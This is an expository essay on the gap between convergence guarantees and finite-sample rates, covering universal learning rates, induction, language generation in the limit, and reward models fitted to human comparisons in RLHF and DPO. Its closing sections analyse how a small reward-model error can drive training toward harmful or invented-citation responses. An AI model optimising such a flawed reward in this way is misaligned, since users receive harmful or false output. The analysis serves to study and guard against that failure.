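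The table compares uniform rates with rates whose constants depend on the distribution.

| Class of candidates | Uniform rate | Best rule, distribution-dependent | Worst best-fitting candidate, distribution-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | 1/n | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1/n | exponential | 1/n |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
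| Half or more of one block | none | exponential | arbitrarily slow |
| All functions | none | arbitrarily slow | may never converge |

Realizability rarely holds in practice, because labels are noisy and the truth may lie outside the class. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption and measures the excess over the best error in the class. Finite classes keep their exponential rate. Infinite classes that had an exponential rate in the realizable case now have one just short of exponential, and those that had a linear rate now have the rate o(n^(−1/2)), meaning that the excess error multiplied by √n tends to zero. This product tends to zero on every distribution, but no rate for its convergence holds on all of them. The remaining classes are still arbitrarily slow. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds the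 same rates for empirical risk minimisation, except the near-exponential one.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) proves that the same three rates are the only ones possible with any fixed number of labels. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, 2023) extends this to infinitely many labels that can be put in a numbered list, though the linear rate is then known only up to logarithmic factors. It mentions language models as an example with a great many labels, one for each word in the vocabulary.

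*Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) studies a stricter guarantee, whose constants may depend on how often items occur but not on how they are labelled. Exponential, linear and arbitrarily slow rates are all still possible. But with two labels, only finite classes can now have an exponential rate, which means that much of the speed in the original results came from letting the constants depend on the unknown labelling.

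### Real data are rarely the worst case

A natural objection is that classifiers in practice aren't trained on coin tosses. Bousquet and colleagues write that real data are "rarely worst-case" and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which the error fell much faster than the uniform theory predicts. Against the more dramatic readings of the no-free-lunch theorem, Sutherland says that "the world is not uniformly random" and that we know from experience that some classes of candidates work better than others.

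The objection is correct, but it means any confidence in the classifier comes from an assumption about the data, not from consistency. A universally consistent rule converges on randomly labelled items just as surely as on photographs of cats and dogs. We expect it to do well on the photographs after a million examples because we believe similar pictures tend to show the same animal.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) applies one simple model of a learner to different data sources and shows how much the rate of learning depends on the data. With K equally likely items, the error after n examples falls exponentially, as e^(−n/K). If the kth most common item instead has a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+β), as word frequencies roughly do for small β, the error falls as a power of n. For a learner that must see each item once, the error falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), so halving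 it takes four times as much data if β is 1 and 2,048 times as much if β is 0.1.

A suitable assumption can turn a convergence theorem into a finite-sample bound. Suppose we know there are at most 10,000 possible items, each with a fixed label. Whatever their probabilities, the chance that the next item is new after n examples is at most 10,000/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. At a million examples this bound is 0.37%, so Memorize has an expected error of at most 0.37% even if it guesses wrong on every new item. Without the 10,000-item limit, Memorize is still consistent on any numbered list of items, but we can't say anything about its error at a million examples.

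Some assumptions that sound reasonable don't guarantee a rate of convergence. Devroye and colleagues note that the slow-rate theorem still holds if the items are spread evenly over an interval and the probability of the label 1 varies infinitely smoothly along it. A smooth curve can still rise and fall arbitrarily often, so smoothness helps only if there is also a limit on how fast the curve can change. Devroye and colleagues add that one can't tell from the training data whether such conditions hold. Under stronger assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes, some common training methods have provably exponential rates, as Bousquet and colleagues mention.

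People can also measure a learning curve by training on larger and larger data sets and testing each model on fresh examples. These tests are good evidence about the sizes they cover, and 738 fresh examples would be enough to detect the learner with an error of 0.495. Extending the curve to larger sizes again requires an assumption. Suppose that 95% of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 items and the other 5% over 100 million, all with random labels. The error of Memorize falls from 50% to about 3% within the first 5,000 examples, which looks like rapid convergence to zero, but it is still 2.4% after 100 million examples.

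## Induction and language learning: success at an unknown time

Philosophers encountered the problem of convergence at an unknown speed when they tried to justify induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces the idea that a good method of inference should converge to the truth from Charles Sanders Peirce, in the late nineteenth century, to Hans Reichenbach and Hilary Putnam in the twentieth. Later work on learning languages from examples similarly guarantees that the learner will be right from some point on, but the learner cannot determine whether it has reached that point.

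### Reichenbach's wager

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that induction works. Logic alone can't show it, and an argument from past success would itself rely on induction. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted this but denied that a justification needs such a proof. He compared induction to an operation on a gravely ill patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will work, but knows that if anything can save the patient, the operation can.

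Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the limit of a frequency, such as the value that the share of heads approaches as a coin is tossed forever. His rule, often called the straight rule, uses the observed share as the estimate, so 61 heads in 100 tosses give 0.61. These estimates converge to the limit by definition if one exists. If there is no limit, no method can find one, so we lose nothing by using the rule.

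Reichenbach does not assume that the tosses are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. A sequence can start with 61 heads in 100 tosses and continue with tails forever, which makes the limiting frequency of heads zero. Any first 100 tosses are compatible with any limit from 0 to 1.

The best-known objection is that many other rules have the same guarantee. One such rule adds 10,000 imaginary tosses to the record, 1,000 of them heads. After 61 heads in 100 real tosses, it gives (61 + 1,000)/(100 + 10,000), or about 0.105. With 9,000 imaginary heads it would give about 0.897. The imaginary tosses matter less as real ones accumulate, so both rules converge to the limit whenever the straight rule does. But if the share of heads stays at 0.61, the first rule needs 500,000 tosses to get within 0.01 of it. More generally, we can add any correction that shrinks to zero to the straight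 rule's estimate, and the correction at n = 100 can be any size. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.61 to any other estimate after 100 tosses.

Reichenbach knew about these corrections. He replied that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, and that the choice is "not of a great relevance" because all the rules reach the same limit if continued long enough. That is little help to someone who has to bet after 100 tosses. Reichenbach claimed only that a particular estimate is our best wager, not that it is true. But convergence can't make it the best, since the rival rules converge too. Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, pressed this objection and spent years trying to answer it. He acknowledges in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that the arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers.

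### Attempts to single out one rule

Salmon proposed that an estimate should not depend on the language used to describe the data. This excludes the rule with 1,000 imaginary heads, because swapping the words "heads" and "tails" would change its estimates. Slightly stronger conditions leave only the straight rule. Suppose that the estimate for an outcome depends only on the number of times it occurred, m, and the number of observations, n. Suppose also that the estimates for separate outcomes add up, however finely we divide the outcomes. An outcome seen m times must then get m times the estimate of an outcome seen once, and since the estimates sum to 1, its estimate is m/n.

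This derivation never uses convergence, so the extra conditions alone select the rule. They also don't show that m/n is close to the limit at n = 100. A puzzle of Nelson Goodman's raises a further problem for the demand that the rule be independent of language. Call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. If all emeralds examined so far are green, they are also all grue. The straight rule then projects both that all emeralds are green and that all are grue. These projections conflict for emeralds not examined before that time, so someone has to decide which words the rule may use.

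Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, instead studies which methods reliably reach the right answer to a given question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies it to Goodman's puzzle without a bias against "grue". Suppose either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point in the sequence and blue from then on. A natural rule is to answer "all green" until a blue emerald turns up and then name the switch, which is eventually right in every case. A rule that always expects the next emerald to be blue is wrong forever if all are green, so the requirement to converge excludes it.

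A rule that predicts a switch at the 101st emerald, and adopts the natural rule if that one is green, also converges to the truth. After 100 green emeralds, the two rules disagree about the next one. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, therefore adds two aims, converging quickly and changing one's mind as little as possible. The natural rule changes its mind at most once. The other rule may have to change its mind twice, first to "all green" and then to a later switch. A third rule, which gives no answer until it has seen a million emeralds, also avoids the extra change, but the natural rule always reaches the truth at least as early and sometimes earlier.

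This does select a prediction at n = 100, which Reichenbach's argument could not. But which prediction it selects depends on the possibilities the inquirer takes seriously. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they turn blue at the 100th and stay blue, or they turn blue at the 100th and green again at some later point. After 50 green emeralds, someone who predicts the permanent switch to blue will need at most one change of mind, while someone who predicts "all green" may need two, so counting changes of mind now favours blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some published versions of the puzzle have this feature.

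Counting changes of mind also doesn't answer Reichenbach's original question, because no rule that always finds the limit can guarantee a maximum number of changes. Even if we know that the limiting share of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, the sequence can run at 30% heads until the learner outputs 0.3, then at 70% until it outputs 0.7, and repeat this any number of times before settling.

Even where the criterion applies, it doesn't show that the next emerald will be green. The Encyclopedia entry concedes to the sceptic that the next raven may be white, however many black ones came before. It quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Some hypotheses are exceptions, since seeing one non-black raven proves that not all ravens are black. But someone who believes that all ravens are black may be right from the first day and never be in a position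 to know it.

### Gold's learner and the even numbers

In 1967 Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from examples alone. A language here is a set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences, or a set of numbers. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. A teacher presents members of the target one by one, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the target.

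Suppose the candidate languages are the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the learner names the smallest candidate that fits all the examples. If the target is the even numbers, the learner names it as soon as it sees a number such as 2 or 6. If the target is the multiples of four, its guess is correct from the start. So the learner identifies both languages in the limit.

Now suppose the target is the even numbers, but the teacher shows 4, 8, 12 and so on for the first T examples and only then shows 2. The learner says "multiples of four" T times and is wrong every time. T can be ten or a trillion. During those T steps, the examples and answers are the same as they would be if the target were the multiples of four and the learner were right.

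A learner that guesses "even numbers" from the start would avoid this delay, but if the target were the multiples of four, no example would correct it. Any learner that can identify both languages must settle on "multiples of four" after seeing only multiples of four for long enough. A teacher can exploit this by starting with that many multiples of four when the target is the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use essentially this argument to show that no fixed number of examples is enough for identification, even with two candidates.

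With infinitely many candidates, identification can be impossible. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner names {1}, then repeats 2 until it names {1, 2}, and so on. If the learner never names the set at some stage, it has failed to identify that set. If it always does, the teacher lists all the positive whole numbers while the learner names a wrong language infinitely often. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists allow identification. Each language needs a finite set of its members, a "tell-tale", that is not contained in any smaller candidate within that language. For the even numbers in the earlier example, the number 2 is enough.

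### Generating without identifying

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the task, the learner only has to produce a member of the language that the teacher has not yet shown, rather than name the language. In the example above, it can answer with a new multiple of four, which is correct for both targets. They proved that for every list of infinite languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, some learner eventually gives only correct answers. This includes many lists for which identification is impossible.

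The learner considers the first t candidates after t examples and discards those that don't fit. Among the rest, it looks for "critical" candidates, those contained in every earlier candidate that still fits. It then produces an unseen member of the last critical candidate. Suppose the target is L_z, the zth on the list. Every earlier candidate that fails to contain the whole target lacks some member of it, and the teacher must show that member eventually. Let t⁺ be the step by which this has happened to all of them. From then on the target is critical, and every later critical candidate lies inside it. The learner is therefore right from step

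t* = max(z, t⁺).

So t* depends on the target, through z, and on the order of the examples, through t⁺. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes both dependencies. For example, L₁ could contain the odd numbers and the multiples of four, while the target, L₂, is the even numbers. A teacher who starts with T multiples of four then delays success until step T + 1. Until that step, the learner produces the number 1, which is not in L₂.

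When the list of candidates is finite, a more cautious learner avoids such delays by producing only members common to all the candidates that still fit. Once the number of distinct examples it has seen exceeds the size of the largest finite overlap among candidates, the overlap of those that still fit must be infinite, so the learner always has a safe member to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this to derive a number of examples that suffices for every target and every order of presentation.

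No such number exists for some infinite lists. In one of their lists, each candidate is an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, together with an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. After any number of examples, the learner produces a new number j. The candidate that consists of those examples and all the numbers above j fits the examples but doesn't contain j, so the learner is wrong if that candidate is the target.

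With unlimited computation, a modified learner can remove the dependence on the order of the examples. After n distinct examples, it looks at no more than the first n candidates on the list and applies the cautious method to the longest initial stretch for which n examples suffice. It is right once that stretch includes the target, so the number of examples needed depends only on the target. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) calls this "non-uniform" generation, and reserves "uniform" for cases where one number is enough for all targets. But the learner doesn't know the target, so it still can't tell when it has seen enough examples.

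The required number of examples can also be enormous. Another paper, *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, finds that it is already infeasible for regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that generation does not fundamentally require statistical regularities in language, though they see no reason for developers to avoid them. Their conclusion is about why generation is possible, not how soon any system will succeed. Inferring from the theorem that a language model trained on enough text now produces only valid sentences requires a claim about t* that the theorem does not contain.

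### Exponential rates with unknown constants

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replaced the teacher with random examples from a fixed distribution over the target language. They proved that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner then fails with probability at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples. C and c depend on the unknown distribution, as in the exponential rates for classifiers.

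In the example with odd numbers and multiples of four, the learner fails until it sees an even number that is not a multiple of four. If one training example in a million is such a number, the learner has a 90% chance of still failing after 100,000 training examples and a 0.005% chance after 10 million. If only one in a billion is, it still has a 99% chance of failing after 10 million.

Every learner for arithmetic progressions with extra numbers needs such constants. Suppose nearly all the probability falls on a single number x. After n examples, the learner has probably seen only x, and it produces some number j. If the target consists of x and all the numbers above j, the learner is almost certainly wrong. The same argument works for every n, with a different distribution for each n.

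Kalavasis and colleagues also studied breadth, the requirement that the learner be able to produce every unseen member of the language. For learners that write one token at a time, as language models do, they showed that breadth without errors is as hard as identification, and so impossible for most interesting lists. They count a model as failing if it could produce any false statement, whether once in a trillion outputs or half the time. They call the result "*not* a dead end" for language generation. With negative examples, meaning strings outside the language, breadth becomes possible for every numbered list, which they take as theoretical support for training on human feedback. They also read experiments on small models as a sign that real models can balance imperfect accuracy with imperfect breadth.

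### Hallucination and harmful strings

Real language models keep hallucinating, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner makes only finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, therefore allow infinitely many errors but limit the long-run share of steps at which they occur. For every rate above zero, they found a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that error rate but no lower one. These collections are too large to list as L₁, L₂ and so on, because a learner can generate from any collection listed that way with only finitely many errors.

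The error rate in these theorems is a limit. A learner that is wrong at each of its first trillion steps and never again has a hallucination rate of zero. Panigrahi and colleagues mention a stricter condition that would cap the share of errors at every step, but they use the long-run version. Their rates are therefore not comparable to the share of false answers measured in a deployed model.

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, add a second unknown language, made up of harmful strings. The teacher shows labeled examples of both languages, and the learner must eventually produce only new strings that are valid and not harmful. If the supply of such strings is finite or empty, the learner must eventually refuse to answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof requires the target to stay consistent with the examples, which no longer holds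 because a string presented as valid may later turn out to be harmful as well. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that a learner able to generate safely for all lists could also identify languages in the limit, which is impossible in general.

They write that they do not aim to invalidate empirical research on the safety of language models, and that some cases remain tractable. Like the positive theorems, their negative theorem implies nothing about a single model. It concerns learners that must succeed on every list and every order of examples, and a learner that fails to do so may still produce only safe strings at any particular step.

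### When a learner can know that it is right

Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner never gets confirmation that it has reached t*, whereas practitioners track training and validation metrics to decide when a model is ready. They call generation "certifiable" if the learner eventually certifies its output as valid and never certifies invalid output. In their setting, the learner presents an infinite set of strings at each step and may certify the set only if every candidate language that fits the examples contains the whole set.

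With plain arithmetic progressions, two examples are enough for a certificate. If the learner has seen 5 and 8, every candidate that fits must also contain 11, 14, 17 and so on. If the progressions can have arbitrary extra numbers added, no certificate is possible, because for every new number some fitting candidate leaves it out. A simple rule still succeeds eventually: take the two largest examples and continue with the same step, so 5 and 8 give 11. Once both of those examples are larger than every extra number, every answer is correct, but the learner can't tell when this has happened.

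Mansouri and colleagues prove that certifiability is strictly more demanding than "stability", which requires only that the learner eventually stop changing its output. A learner may have stopped at a correct set with no way to verify that it is correct. Letting the learner query whether particular strings belong to the target makes stability, but not certifiability, possible for every numbered list. Even a valid certificate depends on the assumption that the target is on the list. If the true language contains 5 and 8 but is not an arithmetic progression, the learner will still certify 11.

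## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on evaluators who choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The standard fitting method is consistent under known conditions. With a limited number of comparisons, though, the fitted scores can be far off or even infinite, and training with a reward model that has a tiny average error can still produce a language model that behaves badly.

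### When the fit is consistent

The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is modeled as a logistic function of the gap between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and 90% when A's reward is 2.2 higher. Developers fit the rewards to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. For a single pair in which A wins k of n comparisons, the fitted probability is k/n, so the fitted gap is ln(k/(n − k)).

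Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the fitted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Under that model, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the two reward gaps add up to 4.4, so A must beat C 98.8% of the time. If the true figure is instead 90% for all three pairs, then even with unlimited data on each pair the fit converges to the wrong probabilities, about 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C.

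Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding up the true log-odds around every triangle of responses. Every sum is zero exactly when some set of rewards reproduces the preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate the model because people's preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, and because evaluators differ from one another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that it is therefore unclear whether the fitted model recovers the true preferences.

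The number of unknowns also has to stay fixed, or grow much more slowly than the data. If every comparison involves two new responses, each with its own reward, there are always more unknowns than observations. Reward models avoid this by computing the reward from features that all responses share.

Finally, the comparisons have to cover the relevant responses. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which two groups of responses are never compared with each other, so no amount of data can rank a response in one group against a response in the other. When all these conditions hold, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones, apart from a constant added to every reward. Even unlimited data cannot determine that constant, because choices depend only on the differences between rewards.

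### Ten comparisons or a hundred

Suppose that evaluators prefer A to B 90% of the time. With ten comparisons, there is a 35% chance that all ten favour A. In that case the fitted reward gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes ten wins out of ten more probable. There is a 39% chance of nine wins, which gives the correct gap of ln(9/1), or about 2.2. With eight or fewer wins, the fitted gap is 1.4 or less.

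| Comparisons of A and B | Chance that the fitted gap is infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

With a hundred comparisons, the fitted gap has about a 95% chance of lying between 1.7 and 2.9. The chance of an infinite gap keeps falling as comparisons are added, so the estimator is consistent. But that chance never reaches zero, so the expected error is infinite at every sample size.

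The number of comparisons needed to make an infinite fitted reward gap unlikely depends on the true gap, which is unknown. If evaluators prefer A 99.9% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a thousand comparisons all favour it. The fit is therefore pointwise but not uniformly consistent, unless the true gap has a known limit. The win rate is as easy to estimate as a coin's bias, but near 100% a small change in the win rate means a large change in the reward gap.

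With more than two responses, finite rewards exist only if the comparison results link all the responses together. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957, using a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. A unique finite fit exists exactly when one can follow arrows from any response to any other. The condition fails if a response is undefeated, or if no response outside a group has ever beaten one inside it.

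*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the probability that the condition fails. If evaluators compare every pair of ten responses L times, and no response beats another more than 90% of the time, the bound is 90 × 0.9^L. This is 0.24% at L = 100, but over 3,000% at L = 10, which is uninformative.

A fit can also be finite when evaluators spread their comparisons over many pairs instead of repeating the same one. Bong and Rinaldo prove a bound that takes account of which pairs evaluators compare. For 100 responses with the same 90% limit, it implies that about 5,100 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, or roughly one per pair, give at least an 80% chance of a finite fit. Each response is then compared with the 99 others and is unlikely to win or lose every comparison. The bound does not show that the fitted rewards are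 accurate, only that they are likely to be finite.

### Pairs that evaluators compare only once

In the human comparisons used to train a language model, most responses are compared with few others, and most pairs appear only once. If each response in such a pair had its own reward, the fitted difference between the two rewards would always be infinite. If people preferred one response in each pair 90% of the time, one in ten of these differences would also have the wrong sign.

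Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work out how an infinite fitted gap affects the trained model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each response. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight τ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often and τ is 1. With the true gap of 2.2, it should end up giving A 90% of the time. If the fitted gap is infinite, it gives A every time, whatever the value of τ. Their example is a true preference of 80%, which can easily look like 100% in a few comparisons. There is a 51% chance that three comparisons all favour the better response.

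Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In practice, reward models do not reach infinite scores, because developers restrain the fit, for instance by stopping training early. They call the resulting underfitting "crucial" for keeping the final policy near the starting model, and DPO loses it. Ordinary RLHF is thus protected here by developers stopping short of the maximum likelihood fit, whereas the consistency theorem is about the exact maximum.

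IPO, a proposed remedy for DPO's overfitting, replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. If A and B are equally common in the data, τ can be set so that a true preference of 90% leads the model to give A 90% of the time. If all ten comparisons in the data then favour A, the model gives it 94% of the time, whereas DPO would give it 100%.

### Coverage and pessimism

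Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a finite-sample bound for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features of the response. If the comparisons vary all the features, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The error here is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gap over the pairs in the data. Zhu and colleagues do not compute the constant C, so the bound gives a rate but not a required number of comparisons. The number γ depends on how large reward gaps can be, which someone has to assume in advance. If no gap exceeds 2.2, γ is 0.09, but if gaps can reach 10, it is about 0.000045. By this bound, guaranteeing the same error over the wider range takes about four million times as many comparisons.

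A small error on pairs like those in the data is not yet enough for a good policy, because training searches for high rewards among all possible responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a coverage term,

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and v is a reference point, for which they suggest the most common features in the data. The matrix Σ records how much each feature, or combination of features, varies between the two responses in a comparison. Suppose the best response differs from the reference in one feature, and that only a share q of the comparisons vary that feature. The coverage term is then 1/√q. If one comparison in 10,000 varies the feature, the term is 100, and the bound takes 10,000 times as much data to reach the same level as if every comparison did.

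They show with a four-response example that a policy can fail even though the fit converges. Imagine that a response may contain an invented citation, which lowers its true reward by 1, and a polite opening, which raises it by 0.1. (The labels are added here for illustration.)

| Response | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Citation and polite opening | −0.9 | n − 1, all against "citation only" |
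| Citation only | −1 | those n − 1, and one against "neither" |
| Neither | 0 | one, against "citation only" |
| Polite opening only | 0.1 | none |

All but one of the n comparisons are about politeness. The other is about the citation, and the evaluator has a 27% chance of preferring the response with the invented citation. If that happens, the fitted reward for citations is usually positive, and the policy with the highest fitted reward invents one, so its true reward is at least 1 below that of the best response. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The average error over the compared pairs still tends to zero as n grows, because only one of the n pairs has the wrong reward gap.

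The example depends on a design that changes with n. If a fixed share of the comparisons, however small, were about citations, the fitted reward would eventually reflect that people dislike them, and the policy would improve. But for any number of comparisons, there is a share small enough that the policy probably hasn't improved yet.

Pessimism fixes this by judging each policy by the lowest reward plausible given the data. In the example, the reward for an invented citation is estimated from one comparison, so its lowest plausible value is very low. The reward for politeness is estimated from n − 1 comparisons, so its plausible range is narrow. The pessimistic policy therefore avoids the invented citation, and its regret falls in proportion to 1/√n. In general, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret of the pessimistic policy by the fitting error times the coverage term. They also prove that,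 in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Pessimism avoids responses that the data cover poorly, including good ones. It is also hard to implement exactly with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and say that their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. When rewards are not a weighted sum of fixed features, their bound contains a term that does not go to zero as n grows.

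"Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons" says that its results "validate the empirical success" of the RLHF algorithms in InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. But its theorem does not bound the error of InstructGPT's reward model, because the theorem assumes fixed features and, as the paper mentions, InstructGPT's training could also change the features.

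### How many comparisons DPO needs

Wills and colleagues' finite-sample bound for DPO is the sum of four terms. The first measures error from the network's limited capacity and shrinks as the network grows. The second measures overfitting, which shrinks with more data but can grow with a larger network. The third accounts for random variation in the sample. The fourth comes from sets of three responses among which people's preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, and neither more data nor a larger network reduces it.

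The bound's sampling-error term can be calculated. Wills and colleagues use the bound to limit the shortfall in preference accuracy, which measures how often training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If scores lie between −1 and 1, this term alone allows a shortfall of 34 percentage points with 10,000 comparisons and 11 points with a million, at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 21 million comparisons. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the bound does not show that it is. Even when preference accuracy is perfect, both responses in a pair may have become less likely, with the rejected one falling by a larger factor. Wills and colleagues say that the measure does not by itself establish that the model's responses have improved.

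Whether a separate reward model needs less data than DPO depends on the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. They prove that DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k·ln(d)/n, up to logarithmic factors. If ten of 10,000 features matter, and ignoring constants, DPO needs about a million comparisons to reach an error of 0.01, and the reward model needs about 9,200. For a simpler fit that only penalises large weights, they prove only the square root of that rate. Under that bound, the reward model needs about 920,000 comparisons, so most of the proven advantage disappears.

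Shi and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward but the language model can represent the best policy, DPO finds the best policy and RLHF may not. If only the language model is too simple, RLHF finds the best policy that model can represent and DPO may not. Which method does better with unlimited data therefore depends on facts that developers rarely know.

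Poor coverage also hurts DPO because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that people compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a toy example in which a policy can minimise this loss while giving much of its probability to a response nobody compared. It also reports a test on a public set of conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat a DPO model in 42% of the contests and lost in 30%.

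*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) proves a finite-sample bound for a pessimistic version of DPO, but the bound includes a bias from the pessimism itself, and this bias is "not assumed to vanish".

### Small reward error, large regret

Suppose that a developer has measured the average error of a reward model on responses from some data distribution D. Whether this limits the regret of the trained policy depends on the order of the quantifiers:

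- For every D that gives each possible response some probability, and every tolerance for regret, there is an error level low enough to guarantee that the regret stays within the tolerance.
- For every error level above zero, there is a D, and a reward model with no more than that error on D, for which the regret is high.

Both are easy to prove when there are finitely many responses and the policy always gives the one with the highest fitted reward. If every response has a probability of at least m under D, an average error of ε means no single fitted reward is off by more than ε/m, so the regret is at most 2ε/m. With 1,000 equally likely responses, an average error of 0.00005 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1.

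A small average error can also lead to large regret. Suppose D gives one harmful response probability ε. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it at 1. The model scores all other responses correctly, and the best of them has a reward of 0.9. The average error is ε, but the policy always gives the harmful response, so its regret is 0.9. If ε is one in ten million, a test set of a million responses from D has only about a 10% chance of containing the harmful one.

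A consistent reward model therefore eventually leads to a good policy if D stays fixed and covers everything. But no error level is low enough to guarantee low regret for every D. To infer low regret from a measured error, a developer also has to know how rare the worst responses are in the data, which can't be determined from the average error.

The penalty for leaving the starting model helps, but only under certain conditions. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that the regret, counting the penalty, satisfies

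regret ≤ (β/2) · coverage · error,

where β is 1/τ, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The error is the variance, under the data distribution, of the difference between the true and the fitted reward. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimised policy and its probability in the data. To be exact, it is the largest such ratio over all policies on a path between the one that is best for the fitted reward and the one that is best for the true reward.

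If the data come from the starting model and rewards vary by at most 1, the coverage factor cannot exceed e^β. For a fixed β, a single error level is then low enough to keep the regret under a given limit for every starting model. But at β = 10, the mean squared error must be below about 0.0000009 for this argument to guarantee a regret under 0.1.

If the data don't come from the starting model, no error level on them is low enough to rule out a bad result from training, even with the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a particular harmful response 1% of the time, but that response makes up only a billionth of the data. Its true reward is −1, and the reward model gives it 1. Every other response has a true and fitted reward of 0. The mean squared error on the data is then 0.000000004, yet training at β = 10 raises the probability of the harmful response from 1% to 99.6%.

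Dandapanthula and colleagues study a similar case in which the data do come from the starting model. If harmful responses make up 0.1% of that model's output and the reward model makes the same mistake about them, the mean squared error is 0.004. Training raises the share of harmful responses to 13% at β = 5 and to 96% at β = 10.

One can also directly limit how far the policy moves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds how much the average amount by which a reward model overrates a policy's responses can change during training. If individual errors lie in a range of width M, the average changes by at most M·√(d/2), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy has changed. With rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most 2. A divergence of 0.02 then limits the change to 0.2. A divergence of 0.5 limits it only to 1, which is of little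 use because the overrating cannot exceed 1 anyway. The bound does not guarantee that training improves anything.

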